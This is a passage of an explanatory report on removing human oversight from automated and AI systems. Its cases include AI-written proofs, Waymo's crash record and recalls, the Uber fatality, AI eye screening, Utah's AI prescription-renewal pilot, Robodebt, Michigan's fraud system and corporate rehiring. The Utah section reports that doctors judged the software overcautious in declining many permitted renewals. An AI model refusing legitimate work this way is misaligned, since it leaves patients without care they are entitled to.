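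Whether understanding matters depends on what people want from a proof. If a proof shows that a program can't crash, the program's users benefit even if nobody can follow the argument. But the Navier–Stokes problem is about when the equations break down, and engineers were already using them successfully, so a bare yes or no gives them much less than a deeper understanding might. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on the problem, hoped that such an understanding would provide new tools, which might lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft.

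Supporters of automation can reply that AI can write the explanations too. Woit notes that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own accounts of the proof. If AI agents do the next round of research, they may also be able to build directly on the code. Buzzard said of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that such work is now robust enough for others to build on.

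That reply is strong on the narrow definition of progress, under which people need to understand a proof only if this leads to something useful. On the broader definition, a society that can no longer follow its own discoveries has lost something, even if it gets the next theorem sooner. Some people also need to keep up because somebody has to judge whether a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, and this will be harder for people who no longer understand the subject.

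### Which questions are worth answering?

Proof checkers don't assess whether a theorem is interesting. Infobae reports that Buzzard looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field and thought only seven were relevant. Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. Another mathematician, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found it overwhelming even to go through the list of summaries, which was about 40 pages long.

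According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspected that the model had generated some of the questions itself, because they were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that nobody at OpenAI was likely to have asked them. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI took over setting some of the goals as well as writing the proofs, and people who hadn't asked for any of this work had to find what was valuable in it.

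An unexpected question can be a good one, and a result that seems irrelevant today may prove useful later. Publishing it also takes few resources. The harm is the time experts spend looking for the good results. OpenAI could reduce that time by having specialists choose problems beforehand or by ranking the results afterwards. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would help mathematicians see where their own work is still needed.

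### Laboratories have no proof checker

In laboratory science, checking a result usually means making another measurement, which takes time and materials and can still be misleading. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that their robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They argued that many of the supposedly new compounds were known ones whose atoms were arranged less regularly than in the software's models. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

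The robots' experiments and X-ray patterns were real, as the zeros were in T10, but the dispute was about what the patterns meant. Two different materials can produce very similar patterns, so a good match is evidence, but not proof, that the robots made a particular compound. Checking a step in Lean doesn't require this kind of interpretation, because the step either follows from the rules or it doesn't.

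This makes false alarms a much bigger problem in a laboratory. In an invented example, robots test 1,000 recipes, 10 of which produce a new material. The software recognises 90% of the new materials but also mistakes 5% of the other 990 products for new ones, so it reports 9 real discoveries and about 50 false ones. Using ten times as many robots would multiply both numbers by ten, and about 85% of the reports would still be wrong.

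A chemist could correct this without watching the robots. Rechecking the 59 reported discoveries would take about 6% of the effort of checking all 1,000 experiments, and could remove most of the mistakes before anyone else relied on them. But if better software cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%, it would report only about one false discovery along with the nine real ones. The chemist's check would then prevent much less wasted work, unless acting on a single false discovery was very expensive.

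## Driving and medicine without a human operator

A company that wants to remove the driver has to count its cars' crashes and compare them with those of human drivers on similar streets, because nobody can prove that a car will drive safely the way Lean checks a theorem. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest record of this kind.

### 271 million miles with an empty driver's seat

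By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police-recorded crashes of human drivers in the same places, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The comparison covers only surface streets and includes crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

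The totals below are calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's count but not uncertainty in the figure for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
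| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Even a well-driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, but Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault.

Waymo's researchers developed the method, and they have an obvious interest in the result. But federal rules require the company to report even minor crashes, outsiders can download the data, and the result has barely changed as the cars have driven more miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites the comparison at 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with injuries. The paper itself compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports driverless crashes. This method can't measure how often the cars crash, but the results also suggest that driverless cars have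 an advantage at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

The crash figures for human drivers need a correction because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without it, the benchmark would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, but Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

Choosing which human drivers to compare with is harder. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, and Waymo says there is too little mileage data to exclude the drunk ones. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, in a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, partly addressed this by using insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles in four cities, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people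 driving recent models, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims also show who was at fault better than crash counts do. But the 92% figure is based on only two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 72% to 99%.

None of this shows that the cars prevent deaths. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have roughly three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, though that rate includes freeways and country roads. They would have one death or none over that distance about one time in six by luck alone. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. The fall in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, but the cars could still make rare fatal mistakes that no person would make.

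Cheap robotaxis could also add traffic. Waymo answers that its cars would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause more crashes overall. This understates its case. Its cars have injury crashes at 18% of the human rate, so they reduce the total as long as more than 18% of their miles replace miles that people would have driven.

### The people around the car

When a Waymo car encounters something it can't interpret, it can request more information from a remote worker. The worker doesn't approve ordinary decisions, so this is a form of escalation, like benefit-office software that passes uncertain cases to staff. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it grow safely. Its crash record is therefore evidence about software with people on call, and doesn't show how the same software would perform without them.

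People who don't work for Waymo also take part, such as police officers who direct traffic, road crews who close lanes, and school bus drivers. Several of the company's failures in 2025 and 2026 involved them.

In autumn 2025 the Austin school district reported 19 cases in which Waymo cars had failed to stop for its buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one case, a student was still crossing the road. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of buses. According to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could classify a stopped car as blocking the bus and make it drive on. Waymo knew of no collisions from this, so the fault could have continued for a long time without appearing in the injury statistics.

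Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025, and its safety chief said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had come after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

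Changing road conditions have also caused trouble. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars that might slow down for floodwater but fail to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes a June recall that followed at least 13 cases in which cars drove onto closed stretches of freeway. In November California barred Waymo from its freeways after more trouble in construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Another recall that month followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions before its view of the officer was blocked.

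Federal agencies are also investigating a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that even an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder.

Regulators estimated that every car they listed had the flooding fault, but Waymo put an interim fix into all of them within a day of the first incident. Human drivers could not all be retrained that quickly. This advantage depends on somebody noticing the fault. A school district and reporters had to notice the fault involving school buses, and the company may have been wrong to think it had solved the problem.

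### When the driver only watches

When software drives well most of the time, keeping a person in the seat to take over doesn't always work as a precaution. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about the operators of industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. That usually means watching for something to go wrong and dealing with it when it does.

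Supervising an automated system can be harder than running it by hand. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators who rarely run a process by hand also get worse at it, yet they have to take over when it is behaving strangely and needs unusual skill. As the machine improves, emergencies become rarer and operators get less practice. She noted the irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

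Google ran into the attention problem in 2012, when it let employees from outside the project try its self-driving cars on freeways. They had promised to watch the road the whole time and knew cameras were filming them, but one turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Google gave up on cars that relied on a person to take over and decided to build one that needed no driver. The project later became Waymo.

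Uber's test cars did rely on a person. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre to avoid braking for false alarms.

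Avoiding the crash then depended on the operator, who had spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up roughly a second before the impact. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

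An attentive person driving an ordinary car would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg. Software built to drive without human help would also have needed to brake for her. Uber's arrangement was worse than either because its engineers relied on an operator who was relying on the software.

A person who only watches can still be useful. By early 2020 Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a safety driver aboard, without a death like Herzberg's. A company can use a second operator, short shifts and cameras that check where operators are looking. These measures cost money, and Bainbridge's argument implies that companies will be more tempted to cut them as the software improves.

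### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment usually prevents this, but many patients never have the yearly eye examination because it means another appointment with a specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting its images or results. Someone at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year.

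Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company behind the system, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. A separate centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. The software flagged 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease (its sensitivity; 95% interval 82–91%) and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its specificity; 88–93%). The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

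About 24% of the patients analysed had the disease. At that rate, among 1,000 patients the software would find 209 cases, miss 31, and send 71 people to a specialist unnecessarily. The 31 missed cases matter, but much less if most of the 240 people with the disease would otherwise go untested.

A randomised trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues in 2024 supports that comparison. They offered 164 children and young adults with diabetes either an AI eye examination during a normal clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the patients the AI flagged, 64% then went to a specialist. In a trial in Bangladesh, specialists saw about 40% more patients an hour when AI screened people first.

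Requiring a doctor to approve every result would bring back the delay the system was meant to remove. Patients can hold the company responsible instead of a doctor, because it accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has been running a broader trial since January 2026. Software from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including those for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in their health. The software checks a record of past prescriptions, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

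State and federal laws don't normally allow AI to refill prescriptions without a human, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The state's contract reduces doctors' review in three stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a doctor to check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. These terms may have loosened, because Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample.

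After seven months the pilot was still in its first stage, so it had produced no evidence about the software working alone. Over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. The 97% figure is lenient because a doubtful renewal gets two chances to pass. The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it referred to them. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, a doctor would question about 65 renewals and find up to 87 referrals unnecessary.

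Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. The state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The sample is also too small to rule out serious mistakes. Even if the software made none with 250 patients, its true rate could be as high as about one in 80. If it also made none with the next 1,000, that limit would fall to about one in 400.

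The software also lacks information that a patient's own doctor would have, because a record of past prescriptions doesn't include blood tests, a new pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that this matters most for long-term illnesses, the kind the pilot covers. It still advises against requiring access to full health records. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and these people may gain the most from the service. The memorandum adds that busy clinics often approve renewals without much individual review, so the alternative to the software may be only a nominal review.

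In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for an immediate suspension of the pilot and said it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it began. In May the state's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and having the software ask about bleeding before it renews blood thinners. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state later dropped two drugs from the list.

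It is unclear how well injured patients could be compensated. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and the contract leaves patients free to sue. But the company's terms of service said that it couldn't be held liable for malpractice, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. These terms could keep an injured patient from benefiting from the insurance, and Utah has asked Doctronic to delete the first clause and not to apply the cap to prescription renewals.

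In October Utah went further and let software from another company, Nolla Health, write initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels. The software can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). This time the company met with the licensing board beforehand, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

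### Did human supervision make removal work?

Waymo, the eye test and the Utah pilots each gave software a narrow task, measured the results and left a company responsible for mistakes. Waymo and Utah also had people supervise the software at first. Uber, too, had a limited test area and an operator in every car, and Herzberg's family could make a claim against it. But Uber lacked good evidence that its software was ready or that its operators were watching the road.

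Regulators evaluated the eye test by looking at how often its answers matched those of experts who graded the same eyes separately. There was no stage in which doctors approved its diagnoses one at a time. The comparison is stronger evidence than Utah's approvals because the software could not influence the experts. Doctronic could do something similar by having doctors decide on a renewal before they see the software's recommendation.

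Nobody can grade a car journey this way, because a car that drives differently changes what happens next. Safety drivers let Waymo find faults while somebody could still brake, which was surely useful, but they couldn't show that the cars would be safer alone. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on comparable streets, so a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one before we could be reasonably sure that its rate was lower. Even then, the only way to find out how many crashes the safety drivers had prevented would be to simulate what the cars would have done without them, and the most convincing evidence for removing the drivers came after Waymo had removed them.

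Supervision at the start also can't catch faults introduced by later software updates. The recall over school buses covered software that Waymo first released in August 2025, years after its first driverless rides. Doctronic may soon face the same problem. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the software to approve more renewals, now that doctors have found it too cautious. If the company does so, the 91% agreement rate will apply to a version that patients no longer use.

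## Organisations that removed people and brought them back

Utah can bring its doctors back if Doctronic's software turns out to be worse than the early reviews suggest. Several governments and companies have already removed people from a process and later returned at least some of them. From their experience we can compare the same work with and without people, but only roughly, because the organisations usually changed other things at the same time and the two most notorious cases involved ordinary software rather than modern AI.

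### Australia's Robodebt

Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government claimed false debts from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments, under a scheme known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

The government had long compared the income that welfare recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. For the largest and most suspicious differences, about 20,000 a year, a compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to recipients and told them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's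 total, software spread that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and claimed back any apparent overpayment.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 from July to December, then stops work and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly declares no income for those 13 fortnights, but averaging assigns her A$500 for every fortnight of the tax year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule), she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights. With the scheme's 10% penalty, her bill is A$2,860. An officer who asked her employer when she had worked would have found that she owed nothing.

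Officials expected the scheme to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that a package of welfare measures was meant to save over five years. They had found 866,857 discrepancies in three years of tax records and treated them as likely debts. The Royal Commission pointed out that a discrepancy isn't necessarily an overpayment, and that officers had probably recovered most of the money already by checking the worst 20,000 files each year. The officials who planned to do without those officers assumed that the remaining files held far more money than they did.

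From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, while its officers used to review about that many cases in a year. It left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online, although only about 40% of people in the 2015 trials had made contact. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. Information Age, an Australian computing magazine, reports that 526,000 people received debt notices under the scheme. The debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and the Royal Commission was confident there had been other such tragedies.

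IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. But averaging income was unlawful whether a person or a computer did it, because the law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of the scheme that relied on the same tax data when people didn't reply, so a clerk who followed that rule carefully would have produced the same false debts.

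Under the old system, officers obtained information from recipients and employers, and their small number limited how many people a mistake could affect. At 20,000 files a year, they would have needed 26 years to reach 526,000 people, and somebody would probably have challenged the rule in court long before then. But the government could have automated requests to employers for pay records. Robodebt is therefore stronger evidence against dropping an investigation than against automating one.

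About 20% of the people who received letters turned out to owe nothing once they had given more information. The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated in 2017 and found this rate consistent with the earlier manual checks. Even if the rate was the same, the department was now writing every week, instead of every year, to 4,000 people who owed nothing (20% of 20,000). The figure also leaves out people who owed nothing but never managed to prove it.

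Many people outside the loop could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers raised concerns in 2014 about averaging people's income, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. Members of an appeals tribunal later ruled that averages alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages for everyone else.

The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers early on, but they dealt with enquiries rather than checking debts. In November 2019, facing defeat in court, the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. A further settlement of A$475 million brings total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt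 victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people should receive their share before the end of 2026.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, public access to the rules behind them, and a body to audit them. It also wanted more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. Yet in November 2025 the government made a new tool compulsory for deciding how much aged-care support a person can get. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, human assessors collect the data but can't override the result, and some people whose health had worsened were put in a lower category. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported in July 2026.

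### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's MIDAS is better evidence about missing human checks because people took part in only some of its fraud findings. The state ran the system without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, according to Government Technology, and reopened cases from as far back as 2007. The unemployment agency has acknowledged that MIDAS falsely accused about 20,000 people in that time. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the 93% error rate came from a state review of some of the 53,633 cases MIDAS had flagged.

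The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings that had involved a person. If the audit's 44% error rate applied to all of them, about 12,000 were wrong. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, but thousands of people still faced false accusations. One of the system's faults was that it approved and paid benefits, then reversed its own approvals and demanded the money back, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). A caseworker who saw only the final mismatch could easily have blamed the claimant.

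Claimants had 30 days to contest a finding, and the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. Many never received notice of the accusation. Michigan Public (2016) reports that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. That rate should have alarmed the agency, even though people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

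In April 2014, about seven months after MIDAS started, a judge blamed a false finding on a "glitch" in the system. MIDAS went on deciding cases alone for another 15 months. As in Australia, appeals corrected individual mistakes while the software kept making new ones. Appeals protect other claimants only if someone who can change or stop the system studies the appeal results.

In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking MIDAS's findings, according to FOX 17 (2016). The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and to a $20 million settlement with claimants in 2022. It also awarded a $78 million contract, Bridge Michigan reports, to replace the $47 million system.

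### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube lost most of its human reviewers in March 2020, when the pandemic kept them at home. Normally, software flagged potentially harmful videos and people decided whether to remove them. Reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos each quarter.

With few reviewers available, YouTube could either remove less or let software remove more without human review. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the second option, knowing it would take down more videos that broke no rules. It accepted the most mistakes in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. To limit the damage, it mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against an account) unless a person had reviewed the video.

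YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June (Axios, *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 2020), up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter (Tubefilter, 2020). Users appealed about 325,000 of the removals (International Business Times, *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*, 2020). That was twice as many as before, and YouTube restored half of the appealed videos, up from a quarter. These figures imply that YouTube reversed about 1.4% of all removals, up from about 0.7%.

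The true error rate could be much higher, because users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and the figures leave out mistakes that users didn't notice or didn't think were worth appealing. The other removals are very unlikely to have been mistaken as often as the appealed ones, since people whose videos clearly broke the rules had less reason to appeal. If they were mistaken as often, YouTube wrongly removed more than five million videos.

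YouTube was bringing reviewers back by September, according to MyJoyOnline. Digital Trends quotes YouTube's chief product officer saying that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". YouTube assigned returning reviewers where it thought they would make the most difference, and it still relies on appeals to catch some mistakes, according to YouTube's *Our Policies*.

This is unusually good evidence because the pandemic, rather than a manager's confidence in the software, determined when reviewers left. Still, YouTube also set its software to remove videos less cautiously, so nobody can tell how many of the extra mistakes came from that choice and how many from the missing reviewers. YouTube's decision was easier to defend than Michigan's because YouTube can restore a wrongly removed video, usually with little lasting harm, whereas a claimant may have lost a home by the time the state admits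 its mistake.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, stopped most hiring outside engineering in 2023 and launched a customer service chatbot in early 2024. Klarna said the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents and, in its first month, handled two thirds of customer service chats and satisfied customers about as well as people did.

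In May 2025 Klarna said it was hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. In an interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*, he promised that customers would always be able to reach a person if they wanted one.

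The good early satisfaction scores and the later complaints about quality could both be accurate. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 chats are routine and 100 are unusual. A chatbot raises satisfaction with routine chats from 85% to 88%, but lowers it from 70% to 40% for the unusual ones. The average barely changes, from 83.5% to 83.2%, while 30 more customers with difficult problems go away unhappy. (These figures are invented, and the evidence that Klarna's service got worse is mainly Siemiatkowski's own statement.)

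Klarna's reversal was much smaller than many headlines suggested. By autumn 2025 its chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that the company had about 7,000 employees in 2022 and 3,000 by early 2026, and that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030. Klarna brought some people back and now uses escalation, with people handling the more complicated questions, but it continues to give more work to AI.

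Commonwealth Bank of Australia completely reversed a much smaller cut. In 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But the bank was offering staff overtime and having team leaders answer phones, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The Work AI Handed Back*. It cancelled the cuts within about a month, after the employees' union challenged them. The bank admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI*.

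The bank's own figures should have raised doubts. A fall of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 for each of the 45 workers, or nine a working day. For that to be a full-time job, each call would have to take about 50 minutes. Either the bot had done the work of far fewer than 45 people, or those workers did a lot of work besides the calls it took over.

Thubron blames the bot's poor performance for a rise in calls. That is plausible, because customers who don't get an answer often ring again, but calls to a bank also rise for reasons unrelated to its software. The case is stronger evidence that the bank misjudged its workload than that the bot was bad.

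### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford had hoped automated tools would help fix quality problems that had cost it billions. But its systems, including 900 AI cameras, missed defects that experienced engineers caught, according to CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short*. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality car.

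Over three years Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards". Some had worked there before and others came from suppliers. They train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools, Transport Topics reports. Illingworth writes that Ford had let these engineers go when it automated quality checks, but IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* notes that Ford has never said all 350 left because of AI. Ford is therefore a clearer example of a firm undervaluing experience than of one replacing its inspectors and then rehiring them.

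The story became popular because it seems to have a happy ending. Ford (2026) says it rose from 15th in 2023 to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's study of new cars. The study counts the problems owners report in their first 90 days, and Porsche did better overall, according to J.D. Power's *Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality, JD Power Finds* (2026). The year before, Ford issued more than 150 recalls covering about 13 million vehicles, according to CarBuzz's *Ford Discovered An Upside to Recalling 13 Million Vehicles Last Year* (2026). Both can be true because many recalls concern cars built years earlier, but it's too early to tell whether the new cars will last.

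It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from the veterans, because they arrived gradually while Ford was changing other things, and a company spokesperson said AI had contributed too. The veterans are now reprogramming the tools, which turns their experience into something software can use. This is another example of the codifier's curse, because if they do it well, Ford may need fewer people like them in future.

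### How common are reversals?

News coverage is a poor guide to how often firms bring people back after automating their jobs. Suppose 1,000 firms automate a job and 100 of them later bring people back. If newspapers report half of the reversals but only 2% of the other cases, readers will see 50 stories about firms that reversed and 18 about firms that didn't. They might conclude that about three quarters of firms brought people back, when only a tenth did. Some failures also go unreported, because a company whose service gets worse may decide the savings are worth it and never rehire anyone.

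The most popular statistic comes from Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire. According to IBTimes UK, the firm surveyed 2,000 US hiring managers, and 32% said they had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) instead gives the figure as just under a third of only those US and Canadian managers who had cut a role for AI.

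If half of 2,000 managers had cut a role, the first version would mean that 640 of those 1,000 had rehired, and the second that 320 had. Neither version shows how many jobs came back, because a manager who cut 20 jobs and refilled one would count as having rehired, just like one who refilled all 20.

Of the managers who had rehired people, 40% said they did so because AI couldn't replace people's knowledge of the organisation, 38% because they had needed more human oversight than they expected, and 35% because they had gained less productivity than they had hoped.

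Another survey, by the workforce-planning company Orgvue, found that 39% of business leaders had made staff redundant because of AI. Of these, 55% (about 21% of all the leaders) admitted to making wrong decisions about the redundancies, though that does not mean they reversed them. Thubron also cites the research firm Forrester, which predicted that about half of AI-related layoffs would be reversed. Meanwhile, Thubron notes, the software company Oracle is shedding 21,000 jobs and says AI is part of the reason.

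### Firms that kept the automation

IBM has kept AskHR, an AI agent that answers employees' questions about things like pay and leave. According to Illingworth, it handles 94% of these questions without a person. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI had replaced the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, but that total employment had risen because the company was hiring more programmers and salespeople.

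IBM seems to have automated one task successfully and found other work for people, although many articles list it among the firms that changed their minds. In February 2026 it announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that AI can supposedly do. Hiring junior staff across a company isn't the same as giving AskHR's work back to people. Information Age says IBM cut 8,000 workers in 2023 and rehired some, but Krishna said that year that AI might replace about 7,800 back-office jobs over five years, partly through vacancies left unfilled.

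Ikea made that change more deliberately. Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer enquiries. Instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs, it retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers, IBTimes UK reports. The company has reported €1.3 billion in revenue, before costs, from its interior design business, though it would have earned some of this without the retraining.

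Brynjolfsson's argument about new kinds of work fits Ikea well. The company let software answer common questions and used the time this freed to sell a service customers wanted. Not every employer has such a service. An unemployment agency that automates half of its calls can't retrain its staff for sales, but it could have them spend longer with the claimants whose cases are hardest.

### The work nobody counted

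Illingworth thinks that companies that bring people back had miscalculated, because they counted what automation produced but not the problems that people had been handling. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the measurability gap that Catalini and colleagues describe for whole economies.

| Organisation | What managers could count | What staff had also been doing | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
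| Commonwealth Bank | Calls the bot took | Coping with the rest of the workload | About 1 month |
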